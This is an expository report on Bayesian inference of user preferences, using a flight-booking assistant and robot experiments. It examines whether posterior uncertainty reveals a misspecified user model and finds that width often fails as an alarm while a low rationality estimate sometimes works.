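# Does posterior uncertainty reveal that an AI system's model of its user is wrong?

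## How an assistant infers preferences and how its model can be wrong

Preference inference, or reward learning, is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. A system observes some choices, assumes a rule that connects preferences to choices, and looks for the preferences that would make the observed choices likely. Film recommenders, household robots and chatbots trained on human ratings all rely on this kind of inference. Many of these systems keep a probability distribution over the preferences a user might have, instead of a single best guess. The question here is whether a system with false assumptions about its user will at least end up unsure, so that the spread of this distribution can serve as a warning.

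Suppose a travel assistant helps one user book flights. It shows her two flights at a time and observes which one she picks. Its designers assumed that she cares only about price and duration.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program much like this one, called the Bayesian Assistant. The paper tests it on 624 simulated users with different tastes in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, a user chose among three flights and the program updated its probabilities for all 624 possible users. It predicted choices among new flights with 58% accuracy after one round and 81% after five. However, every simulated user was one of the 624 that the program considered possible, and a real traveller's preferences may match none of them.

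### The choice rule

The assistant gives each flight a utility, a number that is higher the better the flight suits the user:

utility = θ_price × price + θ_duration × duration

The assistant does not know the user's preference weights, θ. Suppose each extra €100 lowers her utility by 1 unit and each extra hour of flying lowers it by 0.8. A five-hour flight at €180 then scores −5.8 and a three-hour flight at €240 scores −4.8, so the faster flight scores higher by 1.

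People do not always pick the option that a model rates highest, so the assistant also needs a rule for turning utilities into choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × utility). With two flights, A and B, it becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The rationality parameter β sets how closely the user's choices follow the modelled utility. With a utility difference of 1, the user picks the higher-rated flight with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3, and the probability approaches 1 as β grows. At any β above zero, mistakes are common when two flights have nearly equal utility and rare when one is far better.

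The weights, β and the rule together make up the user model, which is the assistant's account of how preferences produce choices. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treated demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as Boltzmann choices from some set of options. As a reason for using the rule, they showed that it is the maximum-entropy description of a person who settles for options that fall, on average, within some margin of the best. This means that it assumes as little as possible beyond that margin. A wider margin gives a lower β.

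Researchers often set β without examining what value it should take. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work tended either to leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to fix it at a rule-of-thumb value. The same practice is found in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. This method uses the two-option formula above, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes β there as a fixed number representing the overall noisiness of the feedback.

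An assistant can also learn β along with θ. But β multiplies the utility, so doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A model that estimates both therefore has to fix the scale of θ, for example by holding the size of one weight constant.

### From choices to a posterior

In Bayesian updating, the assistant starts with a prior, which is the probability of each parameter value before it has observed any choices. When it observes a choice, it multiplies each value's prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of that choice under that value. It then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. The posterior serves as the prior for the next choice.

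For a simple example, suppose the assistant already knows θ and is unsure only whether β is 0, 1 or 3, with equal prior probabilities. The utility difference is 1 in every pair. The user first picks the higher-rated flight, which has a likelihood of 0.50, 0.73 or 0.95 under the three values of β. The assistant multiplies each likelihood by the prior of one third and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.23, 0.33 and 0.44. In the next pair, she picks the lower-rated flight, which has likelihoods of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.05, and the assistant repeats the calculation with those posterior probabilities as its new prior.

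| | Prior | After she picks the higher-rated flight | After she then picks the lower-rated flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| β = 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Mean of β | 1.33 | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Standard deviation of β | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.88 |

The last two rows measure different things. The location of a posterior is where its centre lies, here the mean. The width is how far it spreads around that centre, here the standard deviation. (Some authors prefer other measures of width. Ghosal and colleagues, for instance, follow earlier work in using entropy as a gauge of a robot's confidence.)

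A posterior's location can determine what a system recommends, while its width matters when the system has to decide whether it knows enough to act. The film recommender in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) keeps a bell-shaped distribution over eight preference weights and recommends the film with the highest utility at the posterior mean. Two posteriors with the same mean would therefore lead it to the same film, even if their widths differed.

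Just before the second choice in the table, the assistant's probabilities implied only a 0.23 chance that the user would pick the lower-rated flight. She picked it, and the posterior's location moved a long way while its width shrank, leaving the assistant more certain than before. An example with three candidate values and two choices proves nothing in general, and the theory of width has to explain when this happens. But the example is a reason not to treat a bad prediction and a wide posterior as the same thing.

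### Six ways the model and the user can come apart

If the assistant keeps booking flights that the user did not want, the problem could have at least six causes, and they require different remedies.

She may be a noisy user. She cares about price and duration, as in the model, but she compares flights in a hurry and often picks the worse one when two are close in value. The model is correct in this case, because a low β describes her accurately.

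The model can also omit a motive. Suppose the user hates overnight flights and will pay more for a longer journey by day. If the assistant has no weight for departure time, no setting of θ and β reproduces how she chooses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a similar case in robotics. A person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about does not include distance from the table. Bobu and colleagues concede that a missing motive can be mistaken for slight noise when the available hypotheses explain the input fairly well. That could easily happen with flights. If the overnight flights on offer are also the cheap ones, a user who avoids them looks much like a user who does not mind paying more.

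A wrong choice rule is harder to spot, because the list of motives is complete. Say the user rules out every flight above €300 and takes the fastest of the rest. She cares only about price and duration, but she is not adding up a weighted score. The model gives otherwise identical flights at €299 and €301 almost the same score, but she rejects the second. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such departures are normal. People satisfice, anchor on irrelevant numbers and respond to how a choice is framed. These patterns are systematic, so random noise around an optimum does not capture them.

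In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, a co-author of the Boltzmann formalism described above, called the assumption that people are noisily rational "completely wrong", though sometimes useful. She added that a small error in just the wrong part of the human model can have a catastrophic effect on the inferred preferences. Ghosal and colleagues found that a Boltzmann model with β fitted to the person's own data gave better inferences than one with a default β, even when the person had systematic biases. This finding is compatible with Dragan's warning. It is a good reason to fit β, but it does not show that the fitted model recovers preferences as well as a correct one would.

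When the prior is wrong, the assistant's model includes the correct description of the user, but the assistant starts out almost certain that this description is false. Suppose the designers built the prior from the bookings of business travellers, so it gives almost no probability to a user who would travel six extra hours to save €40. The user is a student who would gladly do so. Some value of θ fits her perfectly well, but the assistant needs a lot of evidence before it considers that value likely.

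The remaining two cases involve time. Under covariate shift, the options change but the user's way of choosing stays the same. Suppose that after a year of domestic flights she starts booking intercontinental ones. The assistant learned her weights from flights that differed by half an hour, and it must now rank flights that differ by nine hours. If its model is right, it can extrapolate from those weights. But if she values an hour saved on a long journey less than an hour saved on a short one, an error that was too small to notice on domestic flights becomes large on intercontinental ones.

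A user's preferences can also change over time. A traveler choosing between the same two flights might take the cheap one in March and the fast one in September because her new employer pays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that reward learning typically treats preferences as static. An assistant that does so will pool her choices from before and after the change and fit a single θ to two different sets of preferences.

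Only some of these are misspecification in the strict sense, which means that no parameter value makes the model match the process behind the choices. Missing motives and wrong choice rules are misspecification, and so is a preference change if the assistant pools choices from before and after it. A noisy user or a bad prior is not. Covariate shift does not create misspecification, but it can expose misspecification that was already there.

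### The claim under test

The hope that posterior width works as an alarm rests on an argument that people rarely spell out. In its strongest form it has three premises:

1. A wrong user model explains the user's choices badly.
2. If the model explains the choices badly, the assistant stays unsure about the user.
3. If the assistant is unsure, its posterior is wide.

So a wide posterior is a warning that the model is wrong, and a narrow one is a reassurance that it is right.

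Some researchers believe roughly that an assistant's uncertainty reveals when its model of the user is wrong. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, a paper on home assistants, expect uncertainty to rise when the user enters an unfamiliar situation and to change when her preferences shift, so that the assistant can go back to asking her questions. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, calls uncertainty a useful proxy for distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. This belief seems sound when some of a user's choices make no sense, since these should leave the assistant in doubt. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, used the flight task of Qiu and colleagues and replaced some of a user's five choices with random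 ones. They expected an ideal Bayesian assistant mostly to recover from one random choice and to remain uncertain after three.

If all three premises hold, a wrong model always leads to a wide posterior, so a narrow posterior means the model is correct. If any premise fails, that inference is no longer justified. Even when all three hold, a wide posterior does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, because every assistant with a vague prior has a wide posterior until it has seen enough choices. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, makes a related complaint that a single confidence score for an agent built on a language model does not distinguish a difficult action from a vague request, although the two call for different responses.

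Bobu and colleagues dispute the second premise directly. They argue that a method that tracks uncertainty over a set of hypotheses estimates which hypothesis is correct, not whether any of them is. The theory of posterior width, which comes next, tests that premise, and so do the robotics experiments that treat a low β as a sign of poor fit. The sections on econometrics and cognitive science test the first premise, since a wrong model can sometimes explain choices rather well. Priors that are confident from the start challenge the third premise, as do unfamiliar flights, where uncertainty about the parameters can differ from uncertainty about the next choice. Changes in the user over time involve every premise at once.

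A false reassurance does the most damage in an assistant that asks for help only when it is unsure, and there are good reasons to build assistants that way. Questions annoy people. In the game from which the flight task descends, which *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced, the players earn more for each round in which the assistant chooses correctly without asking. A common design has the assistant ask whenever its confidence drops below a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replaced the threshold with a calculation:

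value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

The agent asks the user a question if this value outweighs the burden of interrupting them. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across four kinds of task, including flight choice.

But both expectations in that formula come from the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the travel assistant has a narrow posterior for the user who hates overnight flights and has concluded that she does not mind paying. No answer it considers likely would change its booking, so it gives every question a value of zero and has no reason to bother her with one. This includes a question about departure times, because its model contains nothing that the answer could change. The first time an expensive night flight comes up, the assistant books it without asking.

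Deployed systems already rely on asking the user when they are unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic reads this as a sign of some calibration, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures don't show whether the agent asks more when it has the wrong idea of what the user wants. This report is concerned with that case, and some arguments for machines that defer to people and accept being switched off also depend on it.

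## What the width of a posterior measures

The second premise of the alarm argument was that an assistant whose model explains the user's choices badly stays unsure about the user. Bayes' rule gives a reason to doubt this. If a model makes the observed choices improbable, its likelihood is low at every parameter value. But the assistant rescales the posterior to sum to 1, so a likelihood that is low everywhere gives the same posterior as a high one of the same shape. The posterior's width depends on how steeply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak.

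### Fisher information

Fisher information is the standard measure of this steepness. Take the assistant that already knows θ and is unsure only about β. Let d be the difference in modelled utility between two flights, p the model's probability that the user picks the higher-rated one, and y her actual choice, with 1 for the higher-rated flight and 0 for the other. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

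log-likelihood of one choice = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

Its slope with respect to β is d(y − p). The slope is positive if she picked the higher-rated flight, which is evidence for a larger β, and negative if she did not. It is steepest when the model gave her choice a low probability.

Differentiating once more gives −d²p(1 − p). The minus sign means that the log-likelihood bends downwards, and the magnitude measures how sharply it bends. The expression does not contain the choice y, so at a given β, a choice that is probable under the model and one that is improbable bend the curve by the same amount.

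Fisher information is the average of this curvature over the choices the user might make. Here there is nothing left to average, so

information about β in one choice = d² p(1 − p)

and the information from independent choices adds up.

Fisher information can also be defined as the variance of the slope. If the model is correct, y has variance p(1 − p), so the slope d(y − p) has variance d²p(1 − p), the same number the first definition gives. The two definitions always agree when the model is correct, but they can differ when it is wrong.

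### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Near its peak, the log-likelihood looks like an upside-down parabola. Write β̂ for the value at the peak, which is the maximum likelihood estimate, and J for the total information in n choices. Then

log-likelihood at β ≈ log-likelihood at β̂ − ½ J (β − β̂)²

Taking the exponential of a parabola gives a bell curve, in this case a normal distribution with centre β̂ and variance 1/J. With enough data the bell is so narrow that the prior is nearly flat across it and hardly matters. If d is the same in every pair, the posterior's standard deviation is therefore about

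1 / √(n d² p(1 − p))

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this sketch precise. It assumes that the choices come from the model at some parameter value, that different values make different predictions, that the likelihood is reasonably smooth, and that the prior has positive density around the true value. Under these assumptions, the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and the normal distribution assign to any set of parameter values shrinks to zero as n grows. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version that drops most of the smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood is concave. The log-likelihood above is concave because its second derivative is never positive.

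The Bernstein-von Mises theorem is the usual justification for using a posterior interval to judge error. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) explain in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the theorem implies an interval with 95% posterior probability also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. So if the model is correct, the assistant can use the interval's width to judge how far off it is likely to be.

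### The same choices on three scales

Suppose the assistant observes 100 choices from each of several users, with d = 1 in every pair. The model is correct for all of them, and they differ only in β. The formula gives these approximate widths:

| True β | Chance of picking the higher-rated flight | SD of β | SD of log β | SD of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
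| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | undefined | 0.05 |

The user whose choices follow the modelled utility most closely has the widest posterior for β, more than twice as wide as that of a user who picks at random. The alarm would work only if the opposite were true. The posterior is so wide because large values of β lead to nearly the same predictions. A user with β = 3 picks the higher-rated flight 95 times in 100 on average, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98 times, so 100 choices barely separate them. The expected count changes much more between β = 0 and β = 1, from 50 to 73.

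In the extreme case, a perfectly consistent user picks the higher-rated flight all 100 times, and the likelihood keeps rising as β grows. The data then set no upper limit on β, so how far the posterior extends upward depends only on the prior. A surprising choice instead makes large values of β less probable. This is why the posterior narrowed in the earlier three-value example, where β = 3, the value furthest from the others, lost most of its probability.

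The order reverses in the fourth column. The standard deviation of log β is roughly the standard deviation of β divided by β, which shrinks the figure for the consistent user and increases it for the noisy ones. Writing the parameter as the chance of picking the higher-rated flight also puts the consistent user last. The users and their choices are the same in every column. The designers only wrote the same quantity differently, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer one way of writing it over another.

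Entropy, the measure that Ghosal and colleagues use, has the same problem as standard deviation, because the entropy of a continuous distribution also changes when the parameter is expressed on a different scale. The entropy over a fixed list of candidate values doesn't change with the scale, but it depends on how the designers spaced the values.

On the log scale, the posterior does get wider as choices get noisier, so a defender of the alarm could adopt that scale. But with n and d fixed, the posterior depends on the data only through how often the user picked the higher-rated flight, and that count determines both its location and its width. An alarm that sounds when log β has a wide posterior is therefore an alarm for low β. It may still be useful, but its usefulness would come from the posterior's location.

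### What a wrong model converges to

So far we have assumed that the model is correct. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of parameter values as data accumulate. This set is often a single point.

That point is the pseudo-true value, the parameter value that brings the wrong model closest to the process behind the choices. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over choices the user really makes, of the logarithm of (real probability of the choice ÷ the model's probability of it). It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give a compact approximation for what updating does with it. Writing K(θ) for the divergence at θ and K_min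 for the smallest divergence that any parameter value achieves,

posterior at θ ≈ prior at θ × exp(−n × (K(θ) − K_min))

up to rescaling. K_min measures how wrong the model is at its best, and the formula subtracts it. A terrible model with K_min = 2 and an excellent one with K_min = 0.01 produce equally narrow posteriors if K rises equally fast around the minimum. This is the precise form of the earlier remark about rescaling, and I would say it is fatal to the second premise as a general rule.

 

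Suppose d = 1 in every pair shown to the user who refuses overnight flights. In a random 23% of pairs, the higher-rated flight is an overnight one, and she always turns it down. In the other pairs neither flight is overnight, and she chooses with β = 3. Overall she picks the higher-rated flight about 73% of the time (0.77 × 0.95). The pseudo-true β is about 1, the value at which the model reproduces that rate. Hoff and Wakefield (2018) show in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* that, for a broad class of models, the pseudo-true value is similarly the one at which the model's averages equal the real ones.

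After 100 choices, the assistant's posterior for β is centred near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Without night flights, it would have been centred near 3 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the missing motive has halved the width. On the log scale, the width has grown from 0.16 to 0.23, but this does not show that the model is wrong, because a noisy user with β = 1 and no dislike of night flights produces the same posterior. If the two users pick the higher-rated flight equally often, their posteriors are identical on every scale, so no measure of width can distinguish them.

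This does not depend on large samples or on d being constant. Under the Boltzmann rule, with β fixed and θ unknown, the likelihood depends on the user's choices only through the total price and total duration of the flights she picked. If two users see the same pairs and their picks add up to the same totals, the assistant gets the same posterior over θ for both, even if one avoided every night flight and the other never looked at the departure times.

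Gelman and Shalizi, like Bobu and colleagues, object that updating only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. They add that including "none of the above" as another hypothesis would not easily fix this. The assistant would need to know how probable each of the user's choices is if none of the listed hypotheses holds, and adding the catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially.

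Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that collecting more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally does not correct a wrong likelihood. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that even in models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior concentrates near the available distributions closest to the true one.

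The posterior can even narrow faster under a wrong model than under a correct one. Suppose the designers allow β to range only from 0 to 2, and the user's true value is 3. The posterior concentrates near the limit of 2. Brunel shows that in such cases the distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n. With 100 choices, d = 1 and a flat prior on the allowed range, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.10, compared with 0.47 for an unrestricted model.

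### The sandwich covariance

If the same user made another 100 choices, the assistant would get a somewhat different estimate. A separate question about uncertainty is how much the estimates would vary from one batch of choices to the next.

Hoff and Wakefield sketch the answer in a few lines. At the pseudo-true value, the slopes of the log-likelihood average to zero, but in any one batch their sum is a little off. The estimate moves away from the pseudo-true value until the curvature has made up the difference, so

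estimate − pseudo-true value ≈ sum of slopes ÷ total curvature

The variance of the estimate is therefore the variance of the summed slopes divided by the curvature squared. With several parameters, the curvature is a matrix D, the variance of the slopes is a matrix V, and the covariance of the estimate is D⁻¹VD⁻¹. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because V sits between two copies of D⁻¹.

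The posterior has no such filling. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved that under a wrong model it still approaches a normal distribution, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but with covariance D⁻¹. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein*, a review of this literature, notes that D and V are equal when the model is correct, in which case the sandwich collapses to D⁻¹ and the two answers agree. When the model is wrong, the posterior can be too narrow or too wide for the variation it is supposed to describe. (Econometricians have built tests of a model on the gap between the two covariances.)

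Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the error can be arbitrarily large. An analyst estimates an average from n measurements and assumes that they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior's standard deviation is then 1/√n whatever the measurements are, even if they plainly contradict that assumption. With n = 100, it is 0.1. If the measurements' real standard deviation is 10, the 95% interval contains the true average only about 16% of the time. If the real standard deviation is much smaller than 1, the interval almost always contains the true average.

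The travel assistant can make a similar mistake when the user answers out of habit. Suppose it shows her 25 different pairs, four times each, and she always repeats her first answer. The model treats these as 100 independent choices, and at β = 1 it reports a standard deviation of 0.23. But she has made only 25 decisions, so the estimate varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

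Hoff and Wakefield found a gap of almost the same size in a simulation. They fitted a straight line with a model that assumed constant noise, when the noise actually grew along the line. With 500 observations, the ordinary 95% posterior intervals for the slope contained the right value in only 68% of 10,000 simulated datasets, while intervals built on the sandwich covariance contained it in 93% or 94%. With ten observations, the standard sandwich interval contained it in only about 65%, because ten observations are too few to estimate V well. Averaging over the uncertainty in V raised the figure to 87%, and adding some accurate prior information about the line raised it to 95%. An assistant that has seen a handful of bookings is closer to the case with ten observations.

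Several methods aim to correct the posterior's width. One raises the likelihood to a power w below 1, which makes each observation count for less. In the habit example, w = ¼ would restore the standard deviation of 0.45, but choosing that value requires knowing that the answers came in fours. Jewson adds that a single w generally cannot correct every parameter at once. In *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023), Frazier, Kohn and colleagues instead replace the likelihood with one built from its slopes and their estimated variance. They prove that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in large samples whether or not the model is correct.

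All these methods measure distance to the pseudo-true value, so their intervals are meant to cover that value. For the user who refuses night flights, D and V are equal, because the overnight pairs turn up at random and the model reproduces her overall rate of picking the higher-rated flight. The ordinary posterior already has the right width, so the repairs would not change it. Its 95% interval contains the pseudo-true β, which is about 1, in 95% of repeated samples, but the interval doesn't show that she refuses night flights.

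### What does make a posterior wide

The formula for information points to three causes of a wide posterior, and all of them can occur when the model is perfectly correct.

Too few choices is the obvious one. Width falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many choices. At β = 1 and d = 1, five choices give a standard deviation of about 1, as large as β itself. (With so few choices the normal approximation is rough and the prior matters a good deal.)

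The posterior can also stay wide because the choices are uninformative. If the flights in each pair are almost equally good, say d = 0.1, even a careful user picks almost at random. A hundred such choices at β = 1 leave a standard deviation of 2.0, nearly nine times the figure for d = 1. Very lopsided pairs are also uninformative, because almost any user takes the better flight. At d = 10 the standard deviation is about 1.5. Choices are most informative when β × d is about 2.4, where the user picks the better flight about 92% of the time. An assistant that shows poorly chosen pairs will therefore have a wide posterior even for a user it models correctly.

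The data cannot separate some parameters at all. Suppose that every hour saved on the user's usual route costs an extra €50. With the earlier weights of 1 per €100 and 0.8 per hour, a flight that is an hour shorter gains her 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Weights of 2 and 1.3 also give 0.3, and so do 0.2 and 0.4. The assistant can learn the 0.3 very precisely without learning which pair of weights is right. Its posterior becomes a long, thin ridge, and only the prior limits its length. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that putting a prior on such quantities resolves anything, and prefer to state explicitly which combinations the data leave undetermined.

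When a posterior is wide in one of these ways, the assistant should collect more choices or show the user more varied flights, though neither step adds a missing motive to the model.

### Wrong models that never settle

A wrong model does not always settle on one answer, and the exceptions offer the best remaining defense of the second premise. Berk's result allows for more than one closest parameter value, and he gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them.

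Suppose the assistant considers only two possible users, one who cares mainly about price and one who cares mainly about time. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a fast one, the first would take the cheap flight with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. The real user takes each kind of flight half the time, so the two hypotheses are equally wrong, and one might expect the assistant to end up giving each a probability of 0.5.

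After many choices, the posterior almost never stays split between the two hypotheses. Each cheap choice multiplies the odds in favour of the price-minded hypothesis by about 2.7, and each fast choice divides them by the same factor. The logarithm of the odds is therefore the number of cheap choices minus the number of fast ones, which is a random walk. After 100 choices the difference is typically around 10, which means odds of 22,000 to 1. The chance that both hypotheses still have at least 5% probability is about 24% after 100 choices and 2% after 10,000. The blog post *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) describes this as Berk's paradox: the posterior concentrates entirely on one of two equally good models, chosen in effect by a fair coin toss. A later post, *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025), argues that choosing variables for a regression leads to the same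 overconfidence, because small differences in fit between wrong models produce lopsided probabilities.

A random walk also keeps returning to zero, so the assistant will eventually switch to the other hypothesis, and then back. Gelman and Shalizi describe a posterior that can alternate between such values forever. That posterior is narrow at nearly every moment, but its location keeps moving, which reveals the problem.

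As an exception, a posterior can stay wide because the model is wrong. In some simulations Bochkina reports, mixing the predictions of several parameter values came closer to the truth than any single value could, and the posterior approached the best mixture instead of the best single value. A mixture needs weight on more than one value, so the posterior stayed spread out. This exception requires a particular kind of wrong model, and the model in the night-flight example is not of that kind.

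The assistant can also cause the instability, because it decides which flights the user sees. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied this with Thompson sampling, a method that draws a parameter value at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. Dai proved that when the true process is outside a finite list of candidates, the posterior probability outside a "pseudo-truth set" still shrinks exponentially, whichever actions the method takes, but the posterior may never settle within that set. It can settle on one value only if that value fits at least as well as its rivals under the action the method takes when it assumes that value. Otherwise, the action produces evidence against the value. A travel assistant that leans towards one set of weights might show flights where a second set better predicts the user's choices,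 then switch to the second set and show flights that favour the first again.

In Dai's simulations, a seller assumed that revenue was a smooth, single-peaked function of price, but the real curve dipped near the top. The peak of the posterior did not converge to a single point, and different runs could end up in different places. A posterior can be narrow at each step even while its peak moves, so this instability is no more reliable than the two-hypothesis case at producing a wide posterior. The seller kept losing a roughly constant amount per period compared with the best price, but average performance stayed fairly close to that of a correct model.

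## A low rationality estimate as a sign of poor fit

The location of a posterior may warn that a model is wrong even when its width does not. If a user's choices look almost random under the model, the posterior for the rationality parameter β centres on a low value, and a designer could take that as a sign that the model fits poorly rather than that the user is irrational. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed this reading for robots that move around people, and renamed β "model confidence". For example, a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, and a low β only means that the robot's model does not account for her route.

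### β as confidence in the model

The robot in their work is a small quadcopter that has to cross a room where someone is walking. In the simplest version, its model assumes the person is heading for a known spot by the most direct route. The Boltzmann rule makes longer detours less probable, and at a high β the model predicts an almost straight path.

The quadcopter estimates β in flight. It keeps a probability for each of about ten candidate values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and updates them after each step it sees the person take, as the travel assistant did with its three values. It also gradually discounts old steps, in case the model's performance changes. It then forecasts where the person will be, averaging over the candidate values, and rejects any point on a flight path where the estimated risk of collision exceeds 1%. If she swerves, her steps are improbable under a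 high β, so the posterior moves to low values, the forecast spreads out, and the quadcopter gives her more room. The forecast is wide because β is low, and the posterior for β itself can still be quite narrow.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the version that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 (little trust in the model) and 10 (a lot of trust). They measured how close each version came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

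When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, while the two versions with a fixed β came closer to the person and took longer. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. All three versions kept about the same distance, and inferring β saved only several seconds. The paper's conclusion says the method also made flights safer around unmodelled goals, but the distances don't support that.

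The experiment does not show whether β can distinguish an incomplete model from an erratic person, because nobody in it walked erratically towards a known goal. The distinction doesn't matter for the quadcopter, which should give the person more room in either case. It matters for the travel assistant, which needs more data if the user is careless but a different model if the current one omits the user's motive.

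### A joint posterior over θ and β

Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to a robot arm that learns θ and β together. The arm carries a cup, and its model includes three things people might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot considers 19 weightings of these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It starts by assigning equal probability to all 171 combinations. It calculates the probability of a demonstrated path by comparing it with 1,500 alternatives that the researchers generated in advance.

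A model that estimates both β and θ has to fix the scale of θ. Otherwise, the size of the weights alone could determine whether an alarm for low β goes off. Bobu and colleagues restrict θ to unit length, so the squared weights sum to 1. If the travel assistant starts with β = 1 and weights of 1 for price and 0.8 for duration, this rescaling changes the weights to 0.78 and 0.62, and β to 1.28.

Even then, β has no absolute meaning. If the designers counted price in tens of euros instead of hundreds, the same user's original weights would be 0.1 and 0.8, and rescaling them to unit length would give a β of 0.81. Bobu and colleagues accept that only the relative size of β matters. They suggest setting the alarm's threshold with a few simulated demonstrations, some that the model can explain and some that it cannot.

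Their alarm has a simple rule:

raise a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β given that θ is below the threshold

No flag is raised if even one weighting explains the person's behaviour well. The rule uses only the locations of the peaks of the posteriors for β, so the widths of those posteriors and of the posterior over θ do not affect the result.

When a low rationality estimate signals poor fit, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or it can disregard the input. Disregarding the input partly follows from Bayes' rule. At β = 0, every θ gives the observed behaviour the same probability, so the posterior over θ equals the prior.

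### The demonstration study

Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The researchers told them what to prioritise, which in two of the four scenarios was something missing from the robot's model. The researchers then computed the posterior from single demonstrations and from all 12 together.

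| What people tried to do | In the model? | Posterior from one demonstration | Posterior from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct θ with high β, in 10 of 12 cases | Correct θ, with more certainty but lower β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | θ spread out, β low | Even more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, standing in a different place | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high β, or θ spread out with low β, depending on the path | Leans towards "avoid the laptop", with middling β |
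| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several θ favoured, no clear peak | Correct θ with fairly high β |

In the second row, a low β correctly signals a poor fit. Nothing in the model could explain why people steered the cup away from themselves, and β was low for every θ. With all 12 demonstrations, the posterior was even more concentrated on the lowest values of β, so the robot had become more certain about β although its model fitted no better.

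The travel assistant would do the same. Suppose a user chooses only by departure time, which is unrelated to price and duration, so she picks the higher-rated flight half the time. The assistant knows θ and starts with equal probabilities on the same nine values of β. If the flights in every pair differ in utility by 1, the posterior mean of β falls to 0.16 after 12 choices, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and to 0.07 after 100 choices, with a standard deviation of 0.09. As she makes more choices, a low β estimate therefore becomes more likely to trigger an alarm, and a wide posterior becomes less likely to.

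The first row is a reason to choose a threshold carefully. The model was correct, but two participants brought the cup too close to the laptop. The peak was at β = 100 for the example demonstration that the paper highlights and at about 1 for the pooled data, even as the robot became more certain of the correct θ. A few clumsy demonstrations can therefore lower β a hundredfold even when nothing is wrong with the list of features.

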